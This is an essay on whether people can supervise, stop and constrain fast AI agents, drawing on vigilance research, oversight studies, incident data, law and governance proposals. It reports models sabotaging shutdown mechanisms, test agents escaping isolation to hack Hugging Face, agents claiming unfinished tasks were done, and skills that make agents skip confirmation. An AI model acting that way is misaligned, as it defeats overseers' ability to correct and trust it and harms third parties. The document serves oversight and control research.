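Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report the rare jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Later researchers called this decline the vigilance decrement. "Vigilance" here means sustained attention, a looser definition than Carey and Everitt's.

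Automation bias is a different problem, because it can affect people who are fully alert. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people without it. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

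In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, but leaves them to handle the rare emergencies that need those skills most. The problem builds up over years, and better automation makes it worse because operators get even less practice.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent must follow a long plan and many fast-moving details while the agent keeps asking for permission to continue. They get tired, start approving by habit, and do less of the underlying work themselves. Passi had seen some of these shortcuts in interviews with 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Developers treated an agent's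 plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesise that tired supervisors could make agents worse. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour summaries that are easy to skim, and the next version of the agent will be harder to supervise.

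Their paper is an argument based on other people's research, with no new experiment. Some of its evidence of mental decline comes from people who used AI for other tasks, such as writing essays, so it doesn't show how quickly supervising an agent erodes the skills involved. People do spend long enough with agents for that erosion to matter. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

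### People checking an agent's work

Two experiments from 2026 measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

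Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, so a supervisor's confidence is weak evidence that the agent's work is sound.

They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairs may account for part of the difference. Careful checking also seems to involve long pauses, since people who resolved a defect spent a larger share of their time not typing. The purchasing agent takes 108 actions in 10.8 minutes, and its supervisor has 30 seconds for each action they check.

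A common objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people only have to evaluate a search result, but have to authorise an agent's actions as a plan unfolds. Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people resolved. Programming skill did make a difference. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This supports the worry about losing skills. However, the overall rate rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. People may be able to adapt if somebody tells them what they missed, which seldom happens in ordinary work.

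A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came right after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are too small for a precise estimate, but if the effect does fade this quickly, occasional visible failures probably won't keep supervisors alert.

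The other experiment was much larger and tested something closer to real-time supervision. By default, Claude Code used to ask users for permission before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do programming work with the agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

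Anthropic published these results to support its decision to hand most approvals to an automated check, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still let most of them through.

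In real use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate proves little by itself, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. Some of the rejections must be matters of taste, and people may also change a plan because they have thought of something better. Still, people seem to think harder about a proposal they can compare with what they want than about the latest in a long series of commands.

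### What experienced users do

Anthropic had published an earlier study of how people supervise Claude Code in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which appeared that February, found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

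The median turn took about 45 seconds, so a user could usually watch a whole turn without getting bored. Staying attentive is harder during the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, though it fell somewhat afterwards.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as active monitoring. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see something wrong. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, people can learn when to intervene. But the interruption rate does not measure how many faults went unnoticed.

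Experienced users can interrupt their agents more often than new users do and still catch a smaller share of the faults. Suppose new users' agents go wrong in 10 turns out of 100, and the users interrupt five of those turns. Experienced users attempt harder work, so their agents go wrong in 30 turns out of 100, and the users interrupt nine. The interruption rate nearly doubles, but the share of faults caught falls from 50 per cent to 30. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain part of the rise in interruptions, and that the product's default settings may have pushed new users towards approving each step.

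Many interruptions also aren't meant to catch a fault. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32 per cent. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help. To learn whether experienced users supervise better, researchers would have to know how many turns needed an interruption and whether it came before any damage.

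Outside Claude Code, people seem to be less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It found signs of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, but both figures are probably too high because the method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Programming may also make human supervision look more effective than it would be in other fields. Anthropic points out that people can test and compare code before they release it, whereas in some other fields checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

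These habits have already changed. According to Anthropic's August figures, 25 per cent of Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off by the summer of 2026. Since 14 August, automated approval has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's main subscription plans, so fewer people now face the choice that the February study measured.

Supervisors may not know that their agent has stopped asking for confirmation. People often equip agents with skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for a particular kind of task. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examined 1.53 million skills and found that about one in 17 contained an instruction that loosened human control, for example by telling the agent to skip a confirmation. More than two thirds of those skills did so unconditionally. The instructions spread mainly because people copied a few popular skills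 that already contained them. Someone who installs such a skill to format spreadsheets may give up some control over the agent without meaning to.

### Time horizons and running time

The best-known figures on agents' independence are the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. It is easy to mistake this for a measure of how long agents run unattended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

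A time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take an expert, and the agent may finish much sooner. If an agent takes one hour to do a task that would take an expert 20 hours, a supervisor watching it has to follow the work at 20 times an expert's speed. A longer horizon can therefore make supervision harder even if the agent runs no longer than before, because there is more work to understand in each minute. Horizon and running time can differ widely. METR had estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic's February study found that only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes.

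A company also can't tell from a time horizon how long it can safely leave an agent alone. At the 50 per cent horizon the agent fails half the time, and a company buying supplies would want it to fail far less often. METR (2026) explains that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, and far fewer than one per cent of those tasks could contain errors. Equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

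Some supervisors rely on software to do part of the watching. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports, based on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening.

### Better support or tighter limits

One response is to give supervisors better tools. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who keeps seven agent terminals open at once and has no good way to see how the work in one affects the others. Adomaitis thinks people need something like a control room, which would show them where to look and let them zoom in, redirect or stop an agent. Similarly, an experienced project manager can often tell when a project is going wrong without reading every email.

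The purchasing supervisor example shows why this could work. Even if every order the supervisor checks looks sound, a chart comparing the morning's total spending with a normal morning's might reveal the fault by 10:05, without the supervisor having to read any faster.

Mitchell and colleagues add measures that support supervisors over months. Companies could rotate supervisors, enforce breaks, and have supervisors regularly do the task without AI. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the supervisor catches. Planting errors seems especially useful because Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that supervisors cannot judge their own performance. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may prefer less demanding systems.

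The other response is to stop agents from outrunning people. A company could slow its agent down, give it fewer permissions, or keep it away from anything it cannot reverse. In 2025 Mitchell and other co-authors went further and argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Limits do not require anyone to stay alert, but they can greatly reduce an agent's output. If the purchasing agent had to wait for its supervisor to check every action, it would lose four fifths of its output, and the supervisor might still approve almost everything. For this reason, Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve each action.

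The two responses are compatible, and Mitchell and colleagues include limits on what an agent may do without approval among their supports for supervisors. The disagreement is about whether support is enough when an agent can do serious harm quickly. The evidence so far is strong against relying on people to approve one step after another. It is much weaker evidence about supervisors with a good control room, because Dissanayake and colleagues' participants reviewed finished code at their own pace and Anthropic's testers saw one command at a time.

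An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would have trained supervisors run an agent for several weeks with the best available tools. They would plant rare, harmful faults of kinds the supervisors had not practised on, and measure the share caught before the harm became irreversible. Then they would double the agent's speed and measure again. If the share stayed high, companies could let agents run faster and invest in control rooms. If it fell sharply despite the tools, companies would have to limit the agents.

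The share of bad runs that people need to catch in time depends on the stakes. In the example used to explain vigilance, the agent was worth running only if they caught more than 55 per cent. The result could also differ by type of fault. Supervisors might reliably notice overspending that builds up over an hour but miss a single fraudulent payment, in which case a company would need the chart for overspending and a payment limit for fraud.

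## Can a running agent be stopped in time?

A supervisor who cannot follow every action may still be able to stop the agent, since they only need to know that something is wrong. Many safety researchers and lawmakers therefore treat a reliable stop as the core of control, the part that should still work when agents become too fast to watch. Sceptics answer that the stop may come too late or miss some copies of the agent, and that there may be nobody with both the right and the means to order it.

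The number of actions an agent takes after a fault begins equals its speed multiplied by the time until a stop takes effect. The purchasing agent took 150 actions in the 15 minutes between the start of its fault and the stop. Halving the time the stop took to work would have prevented 15 of them, and halving the time before the alarm sounded would have prevented 60. If the agent were ten times faster, the company would have to stop it within 90 seconds of the start of the fault to keep the number at 150. Even with a stop button, somebody, or some other software, still needs to notice the fault early.

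### From the escalator to the AI agent

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes a legal and institutional problem sound like an engineering one. Perez, a law professor, asks four questions about any stop:

- What can people interrupt, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who may order the interruption?
- What evidence is enough to justify it?
- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

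People can fail to stop a machine in time even when the danger is visible, the stop button is nearby, and anyone may press it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

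A chemical plant is harder to stop because an abrupt halt can itself cause an explosion or a leak, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. The worker who first sees the danger may not know how to do this safely. For this reason, after a 2012 refinery fire, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one.

On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who set one off and then saw no signal had to act as if he had seen a danger signal. Today a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop.

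AI agents combine these difficulties, and they may also work around attempts to stop them. Perez lists six places where people could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms usually control these, and a halt at one may leave the others running. If the developer stops the model from answering, instructions that the agent's program has already sent may still go through. If the company shuts down the program's server, the program can start again elsewhere. None of these halts reverses a payment already made, and cutting the power may destroy the logs that investigators need.

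The purchasing company may not need all six. If every purchase goes through one bank account, freezing that account ends the spending even if the agent keeps placing orders. Perez accepts that ordinary measures such as closing an account or cancelling a password work regardless of what the model produces. Scattered control matters most for agents with many ways to act and for copies the company doesn't know about.

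### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anything stops a harmful AI system. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop a classification scheme. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 using the same summaries and reports. They recorded what had stopped each system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible. When the models disagreed, Perez decided the case himself if it involved agents or physical harm, and otherwise applied rules he had fixed beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

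In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents (80 per cent), nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies, platforms, regulators or courts stopped it 209 times, and automatic cut-offs inside the system stopped it 32 times. In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. The table shows what was missing for each type of harm.

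| Type of harm | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technical means missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

A biased scoring system in a court is technically easy to switch off, but perhaps nobody has clear authority to do so. A security robot that runs into a child needs better sensors.

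The technical means were also missing in 30 of the 35 such cases that involved agentic systems. However, 15 of those 30 cases involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about agents that buy valves.

The 80 per cent figure is not the failure rate of stop buttons, because the database covers things that went wrong and would rarely include a stop that prevented harm. Perez also did not count withdrawing a system as a stop if the harm was already complete, and some harms were over in seconds.

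The classification is uncertain too. In about 80 per cent of incidents the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed the classification of five. He also classified deepfakes and similar content on platforms as cases where legal authority was lacking, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. That choice increases the count in the authority column, but it affects the physical harms much less.

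Perez classified none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible in principle to stop, probably because he defined "possible" broadly. For example, he counted the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 as one where a stop was possible but absent, although the car would have needed hazard detection that did not yet exist.

### What the law requires

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to make stopping possible. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts are aimed at a running system. The others require firms to take steps such as suspending a service or revoking a licence.

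None of the seven provisions fully specifies how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The AI Act's stop-button clause, which will not apply before December 2027, gives no public authority the power to press the button. The Act specifies whom firms should notify about a risk, and in what order, but not who should switch off which part. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, so it is unclear which agency would act.

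Seven out of 40 is low partly because the 40 include voluntary codes and company policies that bind nobody. Governments can also use laws not written for AI.

### Two stops in the summer of 2026

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The government pointed to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards, which Anthropic said was narrow and already known. After training a filter to block the bypass, Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

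The withdrawal is good evidence that a developer can quickly stop a model it hosts, along with the agents that depend on it. But the stop was indiscriminate. A company whose purchasing agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model even if the agent was behaving well, and the cyber-defenders for whom Anthropic had released Mythos 5 lost access to that model too. A developer also cannot stop an open-weight model this way, because people can download it and run it on their own machines.

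In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, stopped an intrusion by AI agents without knowing whose they were or which model was responsible. The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that ran over a weekend and left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company detected it with the help of its own AI tools.

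Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had hacked a startup, and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Earlier that week, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had described other tests in which an unreleased model involved in the incident also escaped its test environment. OpenAI's August review, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), partly attributes the incident to "difficult tasks without a safe exit".

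Hugging Face had the evidence and could shut the agents out of its own systems, but it could not switch them off. OpenAI ran the agents but, by Perez's account, took four days to trace the intrusion to them. Shutting the agents out did not depend on their cooperation, which is encouraging. But it happened after they had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, and it would not have protected any other company they went on to attack.

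Hugging Face also found that the safety filters on commercial AI models blocked its analysis of the attack, because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. If developers could instantly withdraw every model, the world would be safer in some ways, but defenders would depend on those developers in an emergency.

### Do models accept being stopped?

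Neither event tested whether a model obeys an order to stop. Perez summarises experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish their task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most became more likely to resist when the researchers moved that instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages.

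Those models included GPT-5 and Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced, and the researchers had deliberately made the task conflict with the shutdown. Chen and colleagues used realistic, benign scenarios and found that misbehaviour to avoid shutdown was among the least common kinds, at about 16 per cent. That is much lower than 97 per cent, but an emergency brake that failed about one time in six would still be unacceptable.

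Agents can also be too obedient. In another study, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone who sends a stop order therefore has to prove their identity. Otherwise, anyone who wants to disrupt a company can tell its agents to stop.

Benavoli and colleagues have proved that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot express the rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown order. If developers penalise disobedience by 1,000 points in training, the agent still gains by disobeying to finish a task that earns 1,001. The designer has to rank obeying the order above completing any task, whatever the reward, and then make sure that the trained model follows that ranking.

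### Stops outside the agent's reasoning

Many engineers prefer a stop that works whether or not the agent accepts it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. Their report on managing the risks of agents accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities.

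They want developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, the cycle in which it decides what to do next. The separate software layer that Li and colleagues propose would be one such mechanism if the agent could not change the layer's settings.

Another recommendation is graded intervention, which runs from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and finally shutting it down. This helps when the evidence is weak. Suppose the supervisor notices at 10:05 that spending is slightly high but isn't sure anything is wrong. Stopping all purchases might be an overreaction, but slowing the agent from ten actions a minute to one would cause little disruption. If a fault had begun at 10:00, the agent would have taken 60 actions by 10:15 instead of 150.

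Undoing what an agent has done is the most ambitious part of the definition. Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary. They cite a Google Cloud proposal to group actions so that people can undo each group at once. This works for changed files and calendar entries, but not for a payment that a supplier refuses to return.

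Perez suggests a compulsory delay before such actions become final. If the company's bank had held each payment for 20 minutes, the company could have cancelled all the faulty payments when the agent stopped at 10:15. With a ten-minute hold, it could have cancelled only those made after 10:05, about two thirds of the total. A hold gives people time without slowing the agent, though it delays shipments from suppliers who wait for the money to arrive.

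Bengio and colleagues say that the deployer, the platform provider or both may be responsible for reversal. If both are responsible, each may wait for the other to act. The paper also leaves for future work how to retire an agent permanently, which includes cancelling its credentials and ending any sub-agents and background tasks. Its recommendations are meant for agents that are malfunctioning, misused or compromised, and do not cover agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goals.

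### How to tell whether a stop works

A company can find out whether its stop works by running drills. Each drill should use a realistic copy of the system, with the agent halfway through a job, orders in its queue and sub-agents running. Someone plants a fault without warning the supervisor, ideally at a weekend. The testers then measure:

- the time from the fault to the alarm, from the alarm to the order to stop, and from the order to the agent's last action;
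- how many actions got through after the order, according to records outside the agent's reach, such as the test bank's;
- whether any copy, sub-agent or scheduled task was still running an hour later;
- how many of the faulty actions people managed to reverse, and at what cost;
- whether the agent ignored a stop order from somebody with no authority to give one.

Some drills should use an agent instructed to keep working by any route it can find inside the test environment. Tests on a cooperative agent show little about whether a stop works without cooperation, and models often suspect that they are being tested. Other drills should include a false alarm, because supervisors will hesitate to use a stop that destroys a morning's work. Even professionals often hesitate. Perez cites a study which found that pilots abandon only about 3 per cent of the unstable landing approaches that they are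 supposed to abandon.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. If a stop works in all of 30 independent drills, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about one time in ten. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence, the company would need about 300 drills without a failure. Software can run that many tests of the technical stop overnight, but there will always be fewer drills that involve people.

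Firms that share control of an agent would need to practise stopping it together. Perez wants them to agree, before deployment, on an interruption plan that binds everyone whose help is needed to stop the agent. In a joint drill, an outsider could call to report an attack by an unknown agent, and the firms could measure how long the agent's owner takes to recognise the agent as theirs and switch it off.

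The longest acceptable stopping time depends on how much the company can afford to lose. If it could absorb 50 bad purchases, an agent that makes ten a minute would have to stop within five minutes of the start of a fault. On the morning in question, the agent took 15 minutes to stop.

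## Can limits set in advance and automated overseers replace watching?

Even if people cannot follow a fast agent and may stop it too late, they can still set limits before it starts (purposes, permissions, prohibitions and conditions for calling a human) and inspect its work afterwards. People disagree about whether that amounts to control. On one view, a company that sets good limits controls its agent much as a director controls a department by setting its budget and reading its reports. On the other, the company gives up control when it starts the agent.

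Sceptics worry that people can set limits in advance without being in control, as with a will. The person who writes it can decide in detail who gets the house, and the executors may follow it exactly, but nobody would say that the dead control their executors. A budget seems different largely because the director can rewrite it next month. The case for advance limits therefore depends on how often people check the results and how quickly they can change the limits.

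### The secretary agent

Baum and colleagues give the strongest defence of limits set in advance, which they call "anticipatory oversight". Their main example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of items an hour for the head of a research group. Each time it refuses a meeting, the decision is sensible by itself, but the refusals add up to neglect of the group's students.

The secretary can mishandle confidential work in the same way. Each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, it has a good reason, because the correspondent works in the field and asked for the manuscript. After half a dozen such emails, the manuscript has reached more people than she would have allowed.

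A human secretary would probably learn the principal's priorities on the job, and the principal could ask whether the secretary understood why students matter. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent lacks this background and that talking to it may not change how it behaves. The principal therefore has to write down reasons that human staff would absorb. Baum and colleagues call these written reasons a *normative agenda* and divide them into four kinds, shown here with invented examples.

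| Content | What it settles | Example for the secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What to pursue, and which purpose wins in a conflict | Keep the diary workable, but protect time for students first |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, tools, data and people are off limits | May decline meetings; may not send manuscripts outside the group |
| Considerations | Values and duties to weigh when the rules do not settle a case | Students depend on her supervision |
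| Escalation triggers | When to call a human | Ask her after refusing three student requests in a week |

The trigger in the last row would have revealed the neglect of students, because it counts refusals over a week. It also brings her back only when the agent needs her.

Her job supplies many of the entries, such as her university's confidentiality rules, which bind her whether or not she remembers to list them. The list does not have to be complete, because Baum and colleagues ask only for the reasons she can state now, in a form she can revise later.

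### Specify, run, inspect

Their proposal has the principal revise the agenda in a repeating cycle. In the specification phase, she writes the agenda, perhaps testing a draft on simulated cases. The agent then runs under it. In the inspection phase, she compares what the agent did with what the agenda was supposed to achieve, with help from people affected by the agent's actions, and changes the agenda for the next round.

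She can learn what she wants through inspection. She may not think to write that students come first until she sees a week of refusals. Inspection also reveals cases where the agenda did not rank two considerations and the agent had to choose between them. Baum and colleagues expect inspections at several intervals, from a quick look at the end of a working session to a full rewrite when her job changes.

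How much control this gives her depends heavily on those intervals. The purchasing agent takes 100,800 actions in a week, so if the company inspects its work only on Mondays, a mistake in the agenda can affect all of them unless a trigger alerts somebody sooner. A secretary agent that handled 40 items an hour around the clock would handle 6,720 in the same week, and an apology would fix many of its mistakes.

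The technology also has to meet three conditions. It must represent reasons and their exceptions as well as simple rules. It must keep records that a person can read and compare with the agenda, which rules out a million machine-readable justifications. It must also pass revisions to the agent reliably and soon enough for the next inspection to show their effect.

Baum and colleagues suspect that current agents do not meet these conditions. They point to tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing a task when the system's state showed that they had not. They conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses if effective oversight requires advance limits and the technology cannot support them. A company that cites their argument to justify leaving an agent unwatched has to accept this conclusion too.

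### Four failures and an illusion

The cycle can break down in four ways, which are easiest to see with the purchasing agent:

- **Specification failure:** the agenda omits something it should cover. The company caps each order but forgets to cap the total.
- **Translation failure:** the system cannot turn the agenda into something the agent can use. "Prefer local suppliers unless the order is urgent" becomes "always use local suppliers".
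- **Compliance failure:** the agent does not keep to the agenda. It splits a large order in two to stay under the cap.
- **Inspection failure:** nobody compares the agent's conduct with the agenda. A manager signs the weekly report unread.

Baum and colleagues hold the principal answerable for a poor agenda or a careless inspection. They hold the provider answerable if the system mistranslates the agenda or fails to bind the agent to it, or if the records are unreadable.

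The most obvious objection is that these measures create an illusion of control, since agendas, logs and review dates look reassuring whether or not they affect the agent. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They do not claim that their conditions prevent empty paperwork, but they think the conditions make it easier to recognise.

One way to test whether a written agenda controls an agent is to change a line and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. If a company lowers the limit for unapproved payments from £500 to £400 and the agent still pays a £450 bill without asking, the agenda was not controlling those payments. A year of inspections without a single revision is also suspicious, because hardly anyone gets the terms right the first time.

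Even when they are set in good faith and work, advance limits give people firm control over what the agent must never do, but much looser control over everything else it does. A £500 cap on each order prevents a £5,000 order but does not distinguish ten sensible £400 orders from ten foolish ones. The written considerations are supposed to do that, but they work only as well as the agent applies them.

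Baum and colleagues also consider only a single person as principal. They leave out institutional principals and agents that negotiate with each other, so the purchasing company would first have to decide who writes its agenda and who inspects the results.

### Cars that nobody watches

Legislators have already accepted that nobody needs to watch some moving vehicles. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The Act defines control as control of the vehicle's motion, so no human controls a car while it drives itself. Parliament assigned the duties to others rather than to the passenger.

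An "authorised self-driving entity" has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. If nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. Using a driverless vehicle on the road without an authorised system and a licensed operator is an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills somebody. The government approves each system for particular places and circumstances and can suspend its approval.

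The Act became law in May 2024, but most of this scheme was to start later. The provisions on autonomous travel were still not in force, according to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

German law keeps a named human more directly involved. A driverless vehicle may operate in areas that the authorities have approved, under a "technical supervisor". *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explains that this must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle at any time. The vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring. Under the German government's original bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the supervisor mostly responds to the vehicle's signals. They decide on manoeuvres it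 proposes, deactivate it when it indicates the need, and contact the passengers if it stops.

If the supervisor deactivates the vehicle, German law requires it to enter a "minimal risk state" (as translated by the Library of Congress, 2021) by stopping in the safest place it can with its hazard lights on. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre instead, the vehicle must check whether it would endanger people and, if so, stop rather than carry it out. The law thus distinguishes a machine that always accepts a stop from one that does whatever its supervisor orders, which is the distinction that matters for corrigibility.

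The weak point is that the supervisor depends on the vehicle to report its own problems, so a fault the vehicle does not detect goes unreported. The number of vehicles per supervisor also matters, and the industry association Bitkom, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), wants technical supervision to be practical as services grow. Suppose each vehicle calls once every two hours and each call takes three minutes. Thirty vehicles would keep one supervisor busy for 45 minutes of every hour. Fifty would need 75 minutes, and a sudden snowstorm might make all of them call at once.

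### Handover time

Some cars hand the driving back to a person on board, whom the British Act calls the "user-in-charge". This person sits where they could take control but is not driving, and generally commits no offence if the car drives badly. The car can issue a "transition demand", which requires them to take over within a certain period.

The Act does not set the period in seconds, but regulators must set requirements designed to make it long enough for the person to get ready and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, warn the person again when the time runs out, and respond safely if they do nothing. The person's immunity ends with the period, except for an offence that results from the car failing to respond safely when the person does not take control.

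Germany has similar rules for cars that drive themselves only in certain conditions. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must take over without delay when the car signals them to, or when they should have noticed that it can no longer drive itself. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the signal usually comes a few seconds ahead.

A car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in ten seconds. A person can take over in those ten seconds if the motorway is about to end, but there isn't time if a lorry brakes 40 metres ahead. The car therefore has to handle sudden emergencies itself and leave the human the problems that can wait. Bainbridge described older automation that did the opposite and left the rare emergencies to people.

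AI agents need a comparable rule for their escalation triggers. Suppose the purchasing agent asks about a suspicious invoice at three in the morning. If it pays after ten minutes without an answer, the trigger protects the company only if somebody is awake to respond. The agent could instead set the invoice aside and continue with other orders, so that somebody can answer at nine.

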